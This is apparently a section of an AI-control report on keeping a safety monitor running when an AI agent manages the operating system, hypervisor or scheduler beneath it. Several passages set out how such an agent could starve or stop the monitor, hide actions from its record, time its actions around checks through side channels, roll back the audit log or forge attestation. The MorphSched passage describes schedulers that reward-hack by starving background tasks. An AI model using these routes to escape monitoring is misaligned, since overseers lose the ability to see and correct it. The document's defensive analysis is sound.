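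4. A processor that needs work looks in its own queue, then in a shared one. If both are empty, the kernel calls the policy to supply more tasks.
5. The task runs until it uses up its turn, has to wait for something, or gives way to a task in a higher-priority scheduling class.
6. If the kernel detects an internal error, or a task that is ready but has stalled, it removes the policy and returns every task to the default scheduler. An operator can do the same with a key combination or by ending the loader program.

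Linux's developers promise that the system keeps its integrity whatever the loaded policy does. This promise depends on the verifier and the rest of the kernel being correct. If a task waits too long to run, stall detection triggers a return to the default scheduler, so the task eventually makes progress.

Neither protection ensures that the monitor runs on time or gets a fair share of CPU time. The stall detector has no information about when a particular task needed to run, so a monitor that has to check on the agent ten times a second could miss nearly every check and still run often enough not to count as stalled. The return to the default scheduler may also be brief, because anyone with the right to load a policy can load another.

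The monitor is safer if the policy cannot schedule it at all. By default, a loaded policy takes over all ordinary tasks. A setting can restrict it to tasks that have opted in, but that setting is part of the policy, so an agent that writes the policy also controls the setting unless someone checks it. A better option is to run the monitor in a higher-priority class, such as one of Linux's real-time classes. The policy does not schedule tasks in those classes, and they can interrupt the tasks it does schedule. The agent must then have no right to change the monitor's class.

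### SchedCP and the agent's root access

Loading a policy normally requires root access, meaning full control of the Linux system. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code an empty folder and every permission, including root, and asked for a basic scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. One of three attempts worked. It took 33 minutes and 221 calls to the model, and cost $6. An expert typically needs five minutes. Of the other two attempts, one ended in pseudo-code and one produced a tool for recording scheduling events. On some workloads the working scheduler was slower than Linux's default. The agent could also have crashed the machine during testing, and it had provided no fallback.

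Zheng and colleagues then built SchedCP, which lets an agent decide what to optimise without giving it root access. The agent can request measurements, search a library of existing schedulers, and submit either a new scheduler or new settings for an old one. Each submission goes through several stages:

1. The kernel's own verifier checks that the code uses memory safely and finishes.
2. A separate analysis looks for faults the kernel's verifier does not cover, such as unfairness and starvation, in which a task never gets to run.
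3. The scheduler runs in a small virtual machine, where a crash does no harm, while tests measure its correctness and speed.
4. If it passes, SchedCP issues a signed token that permits a limited deployment. The system goes back to the earlier scheduler if performance drops.

With SchedCP, the agent made the Linux kernel compile 1.79 times as fast as under the default scheduler by choosing and configuring schedulers that people had already written. When it wrote a new scheduler for batches of 39 short jobs and one long one, average latency fell by 20%. Writing a scheduler took 2.5 minutes and $0.45, about a thirteenth of the time and cost of the successful unaided attempt. These results are from September 2025 with Claude Opus 4, so the unaided failures in particular are a poor guide to current models.

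Removing root access is likely to remain useful for longer, because it does not depend on how good the model is. There is less evidence that the checks work. Zheng and colleagues designed them for an agent that may be careless, ran no tests with a hostile one, and do not report how many harmful schedulers the analysis catches. Unfairness is also hard to test for automatically. For example, the batch scheduler runs the longest job first, which makes short jobs wait on purpose but is still a sensible choice for that workload.

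### MorphSched and starved background tasks

In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.5, write complete sched_ext schedulers with no human edits to the code. They tested 120 configurations, combining five machines, four main programs and six conditions. The main programs were a web server, two in-memory data stores and a processor benchmark, and each ran either alone or alongside one of five competing background jobs.

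The main program performed better than under Linux's default scheduler in every configuration, by 26.5% on average and 87.3% at most. This means higher throughput for the benchmark and lower 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, for the others. The others' average latency got worse in a few configurations. Two other models also produced schedulers that beat the default in the six cases where Zhang and colleagues tried them, so the gains do not depend on one model.

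In a selection of cases, the model needed 69 attempts to produce 24 acceptable schedulers. Twelve failed to compile or to pass the verifier. Another 33 passed both checks but missed their performance requirements, so passing the verifier is weak evidence that a scheduler performs well.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a model given a single target may reach it in a harmful way. A scheduler can make a web server respond faster by starving background tasks or delaying the system's own maintenance work. They call this a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what people wanted. The kernel may eventually detect a stall, but a scheduler can do well on the benchmark without causing one.

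MorphSched therefore measures the background job as well. Suppose that this job completes T₀ operations per second under the default scheduler and T under the new one, and that it has to keep at least a fraction ρ of its original speed. Its shortfall is:

V = max(0, (ρT₀ − T) / T₀)

If the background job must keep at least 85% of its speed (ρ = 0.85) and it slows from 1,000 operations per second to 800, the shortfall is (850 − 800) / 1,000 = 0.05. MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if the shortfall is zero and the main program has also met its target, so a gain for the main program can't make up for a shortfall in the background job. In one case, a scheduler for the data store Redis cut 99th-percentile latency from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, while the background job kept 89.2% of its speed.

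This rule protects only programs that somebody measures. The Redis scheduler sorts tasks into Redis, the competing job and everything else. A monitor would fall into "everything else". The generated code is meant to keep those tasks running, but the score leaves them out. Even if the company made the monitor the measured background job, speed would be the wrong thing to measure, because a monitor could complete its usual work every minute but do it all in the last few seconds.

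The tests also covered only one main program and one competing job at a time. Zhang and colleagues describe their checks as "not a formal correctness proof" and recommend stronger analysis and longer stress tests before production use. An operator would have to repeat some of this work after kernel updates, because Linux's developers may change the sched_ext interface between versions without warning.

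### IntentOS and plans made of kernel operations

A sched_ext policy decides only when and where tasks run. *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes IntentOS, a modified version of Linux in which a model influences much more of what the kernel does. A program can describe a request in ordinary language, such as deleting fifty files from one folder. The model turns the request into a plan of system calls and "micro-syscalls", smaller operations that Wang and colleagues separated out of existing system calls. The model runs outside the kernel and cannot execute anything itself. The kernel verifies the plan, carries it out and stores it for reuse.

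Wang and colleagues want the kernel to stay safe even when the model is wrong. Every micro-syscall checks its arguments, the caller's permissions and resource limits, just as an ordinary system call does. Callers receive handles to kernel objects and never see kernel addresses. Each operation must release any locks before it ends, so that it can't block the next one, and undo its effects if it fails. A verifier also checks that every loop in the model's plan will end. Since ordinary programs can call micro-syscalls directly and in any order, a plan from the model gives a program no power it did not already have.

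That argument is convincing if the checks are complete, but complete checks are difficult to write. Splitting a system call into parts exposes intermediate states that the call used to hide, and every new operation has to be safe in all of them. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and speed but report no attempts to attack the interface.

A plan that is safe for the kernel can also be wrong. If a program has the right to delete a folder's contents, a mistaken plan could delete the wrong files and pass every check. Across 31 requests and four models, 98.38% of the plans were accurate, compared with 66.74% when the models had to write new system calls from the kernel's source code.

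Planning takes too long to repeat for each request. Starting a new program took 56 seconds when the model had to make a plan and 4.56 milliseconds with a stored one. Hydra's designers also had to avoid consulting the policy program for each decision. SchedCP and MorphSched avoid consulting the model each time by having it write the scheduler in advance. Preparing plans and schedulers in advance also helps oversight, because people can inspect them before the kernel uses them. IntentOS lets developers review and correct its stored plans.

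None of these designs guarantees that the monitor will run by a particular time.

| Design | What the lower layer provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra | Integrity, with fairness between policy modules as a goal | Timeliness |
| sched_ext | Integrity and eventual progress | Timeliness and fairness |
| SchedCP | The same as sched_ext, plus tests for starvation and unfairness before deployment | Timeliness, and any fault the tests miss |
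| MorphSched | The same as sched_ext, plus a minimum speed for one background job during tests | Timeliness, and fairness to tasks that nobody measures |
| IntentOS | Integrity, and plans that end after a finite number of steps | Timeliness, fairness, and whether the plan does what the user meant |

### Processor time as a capability in seL4

seL4, a small kernel that controls access through capabilities, comes closer to guaranteeing timeliness because a program also needs a capability to use the processor. Lyons and Heiser (2016), in *It’s Time*, set out the aim for systems such as aircraft, where critical tasks must meet their deadlines during an overload at the expense of less critical ones. Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018), in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, describe the mechanism in detail.

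A scheduling context is a kernel object with a budget C and a period T. A thread, seL4's unit of scheduling, needs a scheduling context to run. It can use at most C units of time in any interval of length T, so it gets at most C/T of a processor core. Once a thread has used up its budget, the kernel does not run it again until some of the budget returns. Because the limit applies to every interval of length T, a thread cannot save its budget for the end of one period and then run straight on into the next.

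Priority is a separate setting, and the kernel runs the highest-priority thread that is ready and has budget left. Lyons and colleagues separated priority from budget because urgent work is not always important. On an autonomous aircraft, a network driver has to respond quickly, but the aircraft can tolerate losing some data. Flight control runs less often and must always finish on time. The driver can safely have the higher priority if its budget stops it from crowding out flight control.

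Any program with free memory can create a scheduling context, but the context starts with a budget of zero. Setting a budget requires a capability called sched_control, and each core has its own.

A budget limits how much time a thread can use but does not reserve that time. The seL4 tutorial *MCS Extensions* describes budget and period as an upper bound, and the kernel does not check that all the budgets on a core fit together. Lyons and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a critical thread's budget may have to cover a worst case orders of magnitude longer than its usual running time, and they wanted other threads to be able to use what is left over. *FlaRe*, another proposal for real-time systems, points out that timeliness is also harder to allocate than memory. Free blocks of memory are usually interchangeable, but five milliseconds after a deadline cannot replace five milliseconds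 before it.

### A monitor with 5 milliseconds in every 100

Suppose the booking cluster's monitor shares a core with the agent's workloads, and its scheduling context has a budget of 5 ms and a period of 100 ms. The monitor can then use at most 5% of the core. Its guaranteed minimum depends on how much time higher-priority threads can take. In this table, all periods are 100 ms, no other thread has the monitor's priority, and the figures ignore the small amount of time the kernel uses.

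| Threads with higher priority than the monitor | Most they can use in 100 ms | Least left for the monitor | Is the monitor sure of its 5 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One workload with a budget of 100 ms | 100 ms | 0 ms | No |
| Two workloads with budgets of 60 and 30 ms | 90 ms | 10 ms | Yes |
| Two workloads with budgets of 60 and 36 ms | 96 ms | 4 ms | No |
| None | 0 ms | 100 ms | Yes |

Raising one workload's budget from 30 to 36 ms removes the guarantee, even though the monitor's settings stay the same. Giving the monitor the highest priority is simpler, because its 5 ms then do not depend on any other budget. Its budget also prevents a faulty monitor from taking more than 5% of the core. Little processor time is lost, since the workloads can use the monitor's time when it is idle.

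The guarantee holds only while the agent cannot change the arrangement. The agent must not have sched_control for the monitor's core, or any capability that lets it stop the monitor's thread or detach that thread's scheduling context. It must also be unable to raise other threads to the monitor's priority. seL4 can prevent this because it gives each thread a maximum controlled priority. To change a thread's priority, a program must present a capability for a thread whose maximum is at least as high as the new priority. An agent that holds capabilities only for threads with low maximums therefore cannot raise any thread's priority above those maximums.

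If these settings are wrong, the kernel may give no warning. It can notify a handler program when a thread uses up its budget, and the handler can grant more time or stop the thread. But a starved monitor never uses up its budget, so it never triggers a notification. A separate component has to check that the monitor is still running.

Even a guaranteed 5 ms may be too little, because the agent influences how much there is to check. Suppose its activity creates 6 ms of checking every 100 ms. The backlog grows by 1 ms per period and reaches 600 ms after a minute. The monitor would then need another 12 seconds to catch up, even if the agent did nothing more.

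One possible remedy is to run the checks on the agent's own CPU time. In seL4, a thread can lend its scheduling context to a service on the same core while it waits for an answer, so the service runs on the caller's time. If the agent's harness had to call the monitor this way before each action, the agent could not act before the monitor had checked the action.

Shared services can also delay the monitor. If the monitor writes to the audit log through a service that is handling another program's request, it has to wait. If that program's budget runs out partway through, the monitor may have to wait until the budget is refilled. A handler can prevent this by cancelling the unfinished request. According to Lyons and colleagues, the longest wait is then the largest budget among the service's other clients, plus a short cleanup time.

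### Explicit memory allocation

Memory is easier to protect than time, because a program that holds enough memory does not also need priority to use it. In seL4, programs outside the kernel make all the decisions about memory, including memory for the kernel's own records. To create a thread, a scheduling context or any other kernel object, a program has to supply free memory that it holds a capability for. A program that creates thousands of objects therefore uses up only its own memory.

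The company could give the monitor its memory at startup and let the agent divide up the rest. If the agent ran short, it could not reduce the monitor's share, because it would have no capability for that memory. The company would also have to withhold from the agent the original capability that the monitor's share came from, since whoever holds it can take the memory back.

### How much scheduling the agent could still do

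These restrictions leave an agent on seL4 with plenty of control over its workloads. A program with a capability for a thread's scheduling context can move the thread to the front of the queue for its priority, even without sched_control. The agent could therefore write a policy program that puts the workloads at one priority level in any order. Lyons and colleagues built a scheduler outside the kernel that always runs the thread with the nearest deadline, and they report that it adds little overhead.

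To change budgets, the agent could send requests to a small program that holds sched_control and refuses any budget that would cut into the monitor's time. That program would mostly add up budgets, as in the table, so people could check it thoroughly. If the machine has spare cores, the company could instead reserve one for the monitor and give the agent sched_control for the others.

On Linux, the company could run the monitor in a higher-priority scheduling class and have a separate component, like the one in SchedCP, check and load the agent's policies. The agent would have to run without root access, since root would let it undo both measures. This setup also relies on the whole Linux kernel, which is far larger than seL4.

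Either arrangement protects the monitor on only one machine. The booking cluster's agent also decides which machine runs which program, and it may be able to restart machines or shut them down. A 5 ms budget doesn't help if the agent shuts down the monitor's machine. The cluster's software therefore needs to limit the agent too, for example by preventing its account from stopping or reassigning certain machines.

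## What survives when the resource manager cannot be trusted

The monitor's 5 milliseconds depend on a kernel that the agent can't change. But an agent that administers a machine can often install a different kernel, and an agent that runs the hypervisor has power over every virtual machine above it. Long before AI agents existed, computer scientists were studying how to protect a program from a hostile operating system. They were thinking of attackers who had taken over the kernel, or cloud providers with access to their customers' data. Their results also apply to agents, because they depend on what control of the kernel allows, regardless of who has it.

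### Overshadow

A kernel has to move a program's memory around, for example by writing some of it to disk when memory runs short, but it can do this without understanding the contents. Chen, Garfinkel and colleagues (2008), in *Overshadow*, used this fact to protect ordinary programs on an unmodified Linux kernel. They put a hypervisor beneath the kernel and had it present each page of a program's memory in two forms, a technique they call cloaking:

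1. While the program runs, it reads and writes the page as ordinary data.
2. If the kernel tries to access the page, the hypervisor first encrypts it. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the encrypted contents, and stores it where the kernel can't reach it.
3. The kernel can now copy the page or write it to disk, but it sees only encrypted bytes.
4. When the program next needs the page, the hypervisor checks the hash. If the contents have changed, it terminates the program. Otherwise it decrypts the page.

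Overshadow's encryption provides confidentiality and its hash provides integrity. Chen and colleagues did not try to provide availability, so a hostile kernel can still refuse to run the program. The hypervisor is part of the trusted computing base, so Overshadow does not protect against an agent that controls it.

### Enclaves and Haven

Later designs moved the protection into the processor. Intel's SGX lets a program create an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects even from the kernel and hypervisor. The processor encrypts the enclave's data whenever it leaves the chip and raises an error if the data comes back altered. The kernel still chooses which physical pages the enclave uses, but the processor keeps its own record of which enclave owns each page and checks every access against it.

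*Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven* (Baumann, Peinado and Hunt, 2014) used SGX to run entire, unmodified Windows server programs, such as a database. The paper calls its goal shielded execution and describes it as the inverse of sandboxing, because it protects a program from the rest of the system. Confidentiality means that the rest of the system can observe only the program's inputs and outputs. Integrity means that the system cannot affect the program's behaviour, except by refusing to run it or by withholding resources. If the program finishes, its output is what a correct machine would have produced.

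Because of that exception, the kernel could stop the program even if the implementation were perfect. Baumann and colleagues also estimated that Haven had a performance penalty of 31–54% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. They had only an emulator, so they based the estimate on a model of SGX's speed.

### Confidential virtual machines

Cloud providers now offer similar protection for entire virtual machines, mainly through Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all use SEV-SNP in their clouds and that it slowed three sets of benchmarks by only about 2–4%.

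SEV-SNP relies on the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. This processor generates a different encryption key for each virtual machine and passes it directly to the memory controller, so the hypervisor never has the key (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). When a virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts the contents of its registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on.

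Encryption alone would not protect integrity. A hypervisor that can't read a page could still replace it with an older encrypted copy, or map two of the virtual machine's addresses to the same physical page. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records who owns each page of physical memory and where it belongs in the owner's address space. The processor checks the table before any write, and before a virtual machine reads its own private memory. The virtual machine must also accept each new page before using it, and it can detect a substitution by never accepting two pages for the same address. The intended result is that a virtual machine that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error (AMD, 2020).

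### Attestation

A customer also needs to know that these protections are switched on and that the right software is running. Attestation provides signed evidence from the hardware. With SEV-SNP, it works roughly as follows:

1. Before the virtual machine starts, the hypervisor gives its initial code and data to the Secure Processor, which computes a hash of them called the measurement.
2. Once running, the virtual machine creates a pair of cryptographic keys and asks the Secure Processor for a report that includes a hash of the public key.
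3. The Secure Processor adds the measurement and the versions of its firmware, then signs the report with a key unique to that chip and those versions.
4. A server elsewhere checks that AMD has certified the signing key and that the measurement matches the software it expects.
5. If both checks succeed, the server sends the virtual machine its secrets, such as the key to its encrypted disk.

TDX works similarly, with certificates that lead back to Intel. It also has four registers in which the virtual machine's firmware can record further measurements after launch, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds.

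For the booking cluster, attestation makes it much harder for the agent to replace the monitor with a program that always reports that everything is fine. The replacement would have a different measurement, so the outside server would not give it the key for signing the monitor's reports. This works only if the agent doesn't administer that server or its list of accepted measurements. The original monitor must also be good software, because, as Asad and colleagues point out, attestation would accurately measure an image with a backdoor without revealing the backdoor.

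### Iago attacks

A program whose memory is protected still relies on the kernel for files, network data and the time. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) showed that a malicious kernel can use the values it returns to make a protected program act against its own interests, and sometimes to make it run any computation the kernel chooses. The programs were vulnerable because their developers had assumed that the kernel would not return malicious values.

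Checkoway and Shacham do not claim to have broken Overshadow, because their experiments used ordinary Linux programs and a modified kernel without a complete protection system. They conclude that this kind of protection is better suited to specialised programs, whose developers have thought carefully about each exchange with the kernel, than to existing general-purpose software. While working on Overshadow, Ports and Garfinkel had raised a related concern that researchers had concentrated on isolating memory and knew much less about how a malicious operating system could undermine a program through the services it provides.

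Haven reduced the number of different calls that software in an enclave makes to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls and Windows well over 1,000. Baumann and colleagues put a large part of Windows inside the enclave, which left only about 20 kinds of call to the outside, and added code to check the results. This meant that far more software inside the enclave had to work correctly, though the customer could at least inspect it.

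Confidential virtual machines have the same problem at the boundary between the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) and its host. In *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*, Kleen and Reshetova found 5,198 places in the start-up code of one Linux version where a malicious host could supply harmful input. Device drivers make up more than 95% of the code that uses these interfaces, and a TDX guest needs very few of them, so Intel's main defence is a short list of permitted drivers. The guest also takes its time from a timer that TDX protects and its randomness from the processor, because the host could otherwise influence both.

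The booking cluster's agent could hide actions from the monitor without making it malfunction. If the monitor gets its record of the agent's actions from a kernel that the agent controls, the agent can make the kernel leave some of them out. The monitor would then analyse the incomplete record correctly and find nothing wrong. Protecting the monitor's memory doesn't prevent this. The monitor needs a source of information outside the agent's control, such as records from the services that receive the agent's requests.

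### Controlled-channel attacks

A kernel that can't read a program's memory can still see which pages the program needs and when, and in many programs this depends on the data. For example, a program that processes text may use different pages for different words. In *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015), Xu, Cui and Peinado used this information to recover complete text documents and the outlines of photographs from programs protected by Haven and by InkTag, a system similar to Overshadow. Both systems hid the contents of memory but not the pattern of its use. Xu and colleagues doubted that protecting unmodified programs on ordinary hardware this way was still realistic.

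Other resources can reveal information too. Hähnel, Cui and Peinado explain in *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems* that an operating system is much better placed to observe this than an ordinary attacker because it controls most physical resources. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* concerns a more recent case, in which researchers drew information from the features a hypervisor uses to divide cache and memory bandwidth. AMD considers these methods outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent, but it has closed one related channel. On older chips, a hypervisor could learn something from how the encrypted data changed, and newer chips can hide the encrypted data itself.

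Baumann and colleagues suggest that much of this leakage arises because the host decides both how much memory a program gets and which pages it gets, two jobs that hardware could separate. They propose that the host decide only the amount and that the program choose which pages to give up when its share shrinks. The host would then not need to watch individual pages. It could still reduce the program's share to nothing, so the proposal would improve confidentiality but not availability.

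An agent might benefit from such a channel without recovering any text. It might be able to tell from page use and timing when the monitor was running a particular check, and wait until the check finished. Nobody appears to have tested this against a monitor.

### Physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail. According to The Hacker News (2025), it uses equipment that costs under $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and it can extract secret keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) adds that the attacker must compromise the operating system's kernel. Two attacks from the previous month, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only with an older type of memory. The designers of these protections had assumed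 that people with access to a running server would not tamper with its memory connections.

AMD does not plan to fix the problem because it considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP, as it says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it gave the same reason when discussing a method that could endanger integrity as well as confidentiality. Schneier on Security objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

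Both positions have some basis. Haven's threat model (the attacks it was meant to withstand) included an adversary who probes the memory, whereas AMD had excluded attacks on a running machine's memory connections since 2020. Customers who expected Haven's protection from SEV-SNP were relying on something AMD had never promised. But the exclusion puts customers in an odd position because, as Asad and colleagues explain, they have to trust the cloud company as the owner of the building while distrusting it as the operator of the hypervisor. AMD has since narrowed the gap slightly by adding a start-up check for one kind of memory tampering.

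These attacks also affect proposals to use enclaves for overseeing AI. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which proposes enclaves for safety audits, argues that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to break the guarantees. But TEE.fail requires only physical access to a server and control of its kernel. A provider has both, so it could break the guarantees without the chip maker's help.

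An agent cannot attach equipment to a server itself. But if it controls the kernel, it already meets the software requirement and needs only a person to attach the equipment, whether or not that person knows what it is for. A company whose agent can order hardware maintenance should account for this.

The most serious loss would be the keys that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that TEE.fail can also extract attestation keys. Asad and colleagues report that researchers had already obtained the secret behind these keys on AMD's first SEV-SNP chips by combining firmware flaws. An attacker with such a key could forge a report for a false monitor, and the outside server would accept it.

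### The argument that availability cannot survive

The designers of all these systems left availability out of their guarantees, and newer designs still do. *Sanctorum* (2018), which describes a small security layer for enclaves, lets the operating system destroy an enclave because the operating system manages the machine's resources. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host can deny processor time, memory or network bandwidth to a guest at any time. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a design for running software on behalf of parties who distrust each other, the host can still pause or terminate the virtual machine.

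They left it out because of a short argument, which applies to any monitor that runs on resources the agent manages:

1. The monitor needs processor time, memory and connections to do its work.
2. The resource manager can withhold any of these.
3. Nothing beneath the resource manager compels it to supply them.
4. So the resource manager can stop the monitor.

Stronger encryption wouldn't change the conclusion, because it limits only what the manager can learn or change, and the manager can stop a program without doing either. The protections can even make a program easier to stop. Overshadow terminates a program if someone has altered its memory, and Kleen and Reshetova recommend that a guest kernel halt whenever it detects corruption. Halting is the right response for a program that guards secrets, but it lets an attacker disable a monitor by corrupting it.

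AMD distinguishes the hypervisor's availability from the virtual machine's, and its technology guarantees only the hypervisor's. The hypervisor can always take the processor back from a virtual machine or terminate it, and the virtual machine cannot prevent this or be sure of ever running. An agent that controls the hypervisor can therefore stop a monitor running in a virtual machine on top of it. The same guarantee helps a company that runs the agent in the virtual machine and controls the hypervisor itself, because the company can stop the agent whatever the agent does inside. An ordinary virtual machine would suit this purpose better than a confidential one, because a confidential one would prevent the company from inspecting the agent's memory.

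### Placing a smaller layer under the kernel

The claim that nothing beneath the resource manager compels it is true of an agent that controls the lowest layer of software. It may be false of an agent that controls only the kernel, because some systems have a smaller layer of software beneath the kernel.

Android's pKVM is a small hypervisor that runs beneath the phone's Linux kernel and keeps that kernel out of the memory of protected virtual machines. Windows virtualization-based security similarly uses Microsoft's hypervisor to set aside memory that the ordinary Windows kernel can't read or change. That memory holds things like login secrets and the code that checks which drivers may load. An agent that took over either kernel would still not control everything on the machine.

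However, both designs mainly protect memory. The ordinary kernel still decides when the protected programs run, so it can leave them waiting. A company would also need evidence that the lower layer is in place. Christopherson, a kernel developer at Google, commented during a review of Linux's threat model that pKVM seemed to have no attestation of its own, and that a proposed version for x86 processors would depend on the host's full kernel starting securely.

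SEV-SNP can create a comparable layer inside a virtual machine. It has four privilege levels for the guest's software, and a small security monitor can run at the highest level with the guest's kernel below it. An agent that controlled the kernel could not alter the monitor. The hypervisor would still decide when the monitor ran, which is acceptable if the company or its cloud provider controls the hypervisor.

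To guarantee that a monitor runs, the lower layer has to control processor time as well as memory. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) describes a prototype that does this on a very simple processor. The hardware protects the confidentiality and integrity of several enclaves, one of which contains a small scheduler. The scheduler can guarantee strict deadlines for a limited number of protected programs, even if an attacker can run any code elsewhere on the machine. The argument therefore fails for this design, because the untrusted software can no longer withhold processor time.

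The hardware timer gives the kernel control over ordinary programs, and a layer beneath the kernel needs the same control over the kernel. The budgets in seL4 can also provide this control if the agent can't change them. The prototype is evidence that such a guarantee is possible, but it is much harder to provide on a server with many cores, shared caches and dozens of devices.

*End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) notes that the same work on guaranteed deadlines can bound how quickly a program handles a message that has arrived, but cannot ensure that a message gets through an untrusted network. An agent that controls the network could therefore cut off a monitor even if the monitor always runs on time. Like seL4's budgets, these guarantees do not help if the agent can switch off the machine.

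### The booking cluster's monitor and log

In this scenario, the booking cluster's agent controls the kernel and hypervisor of the machine that runs the monitor. The company runs the monitor and the program that writes the audit log in confidential virtual machines, which encrypt the log before storing it on the agent's disks. If the hardware works as intended, nobody attacks it physically, and the software inside the virtual machines has no exploitable flaws, the three guarantees hold to different degrees.

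| Guarantee | Monitor | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Mostly holds. The agent can't read the monitor's memory, but may learn something from its page use and timing. | Mostly holds. The agent can't read the entries, but can see when the program writes them and how large they are. |
| Integrity | Holds for the monitor's code and memory. It doesn't extend to information that reaches the monitor through the agent's kernel. | Holds for individual entries if the program also signs them. The agent may still be able to restore an older copy of the whole log. |
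| Availability | Fails. The agent can refuse to run the monitor or cut its connections. | Fails. The agent can delete the log or refuse to store new entries. |

A host could make a program use an older audit log by exploiting a weakness that Baumann and colleagues describe in Haven. The host can end a protected program, perhaps by faking a crash, and restart it with an earlier copy of its disk. The program then reads data that is authentic but out of date. SEV-SNP guarantees that a program sees the last value it wrote to memory, but this guarantee doesn't cover files on disk. Baumann and colleagues suggest recording the latest version somewhere the host can't reset it. Sending a network message for every write would probably add too much overhead, so they would send one only for critical writes. In an audit log, these would include every change of permissions.

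Nothing in the table lets the company keep the monitor running on that machine, but the company can detect when it stops. A server outside the agent's control can send the monitor a new random number every few seconds and wait for a signed reply. The agent can't sign the reply itself because only the attested monitor has the key, and it can't reuse an old reply because the number would be wrong. The company can't tell from a missing reply whether the agent or a broken cable is responsible, but either way it can withdraw the agent's rights until the monitor replies again.

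## What verified kernels prove and what they assume

A company can put a small kernel or hypervisor beneath its agent and use attestation to confirm that this software is running. But attestation only identifies the software, and a flaw in it could give the agent access to everything the software is meant to withhold. Formal verification addresses this problem with a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, whose capabilities and processor budgets could protect the booking cluster's monitor.

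### How a proof connects code to a specification

A specification is an exact description of what a program may do. A proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, while testing can cover only some. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believe was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel, seL4, then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, which programmers use for instructions that C can't express.

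They described the kernel at three levels of detail. Its scheduler shows how the levels differ:

- The abstract specification allows the kernel to run any thread that is ready, or to leave the processor idle.
- The executable specification has the kernel search the priority levels from the top and run the first ready thread it finds.
- The C code carries out that search with queues and pointers, in a form that runs fast.

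The proof shows that each level refines the one above it, meaning that the upper level allows everything the lower level does. To prove this, Klein and colleagues define a relation R between the states of the lower level and those of the upper one. They then show that whenever R holds and the lower level takes a step, the upper level can take a matching step after which R still holds. If R holds at the start, it always holds, so the C code can never do anything the abstract specification forbids.

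The proof assumes nothing about how programs above the kernel behave. They may change any memory they can access and make any system call with any arguments, so the theorem applies regardless of how capable an agent is or what it is trying to do. If the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with malformed arguments.

However, the theorem guarantees only what the specification requires. The abstract specification would allow a kernel that never ran the monitor. A company that needs the monitor to run would have to rely on the executable specification, which at least fixes the order in which threads run. The 2009 version, though, predates seL4's processor budgets.

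Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof, which has about 200,000 lines, took about 20, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into general tools and methods. By an industry rule of thumb, a demanding security certification for a kernel of this size would have cost $87 million, and Klein and colleagues argue that it provides far less assurance than the proof. Student projects and porting the kernel to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code. Verification exposed another 144, many of them simple typos.

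Verifying changes could also take a long time. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions that much of the proof relied on.

### Integrity and authority confinement

Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and much easier to reason about. People can therefore prove security properties of the specification, and many of those properties also hold for the code because of the refinement proof.

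Sewell and colleagues did this for access control in 2011. They start from a policy that divides the system into components and lists the authority each has over the others, much like the permission graph for the booking cluster. Their theorem has two parts:

- Integrity: when the kernel acts on behalf of a component, it changes only what the policy allows that component to change. Open Secura's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* summarises this as "no write without authority".
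- Authority confinement: no sequence of system calls gives a component more authority than the policy allows.

Authority confinement resolves the safety question for a real kernel, but only under certain policies. If one component can pass capabilities to another in messages, the two have to count as a single component in the policy. The theorem can therefore show that an agent and its sub-agents can't gain rights over the audit log, but it can't show that sub-agents that exchange capabilities this way stay separate from each other.

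### Information flow

Confidentiality needed a separate proof because refinement doesn't always preserve it. Suppose a specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread. A scheduler that picked one thread when a secret bit was 0 and another when it was 1 would satisfy the specification and still leak the bit. Murray and colleagues, who published the information-flow proof in 2013, first had to remove such free choices from the specification.

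They proved intransitive noninterference, which means that a component's activity can affect what another component observes only along paths the policy permits. "Intransitive" means that permission for each step of a path doesn't imply permission to skip steps. For example, the booking service may send records to a program that removes card numbers, and that program may send the result to the agent, but the booking service may not send anything to the agent directly.

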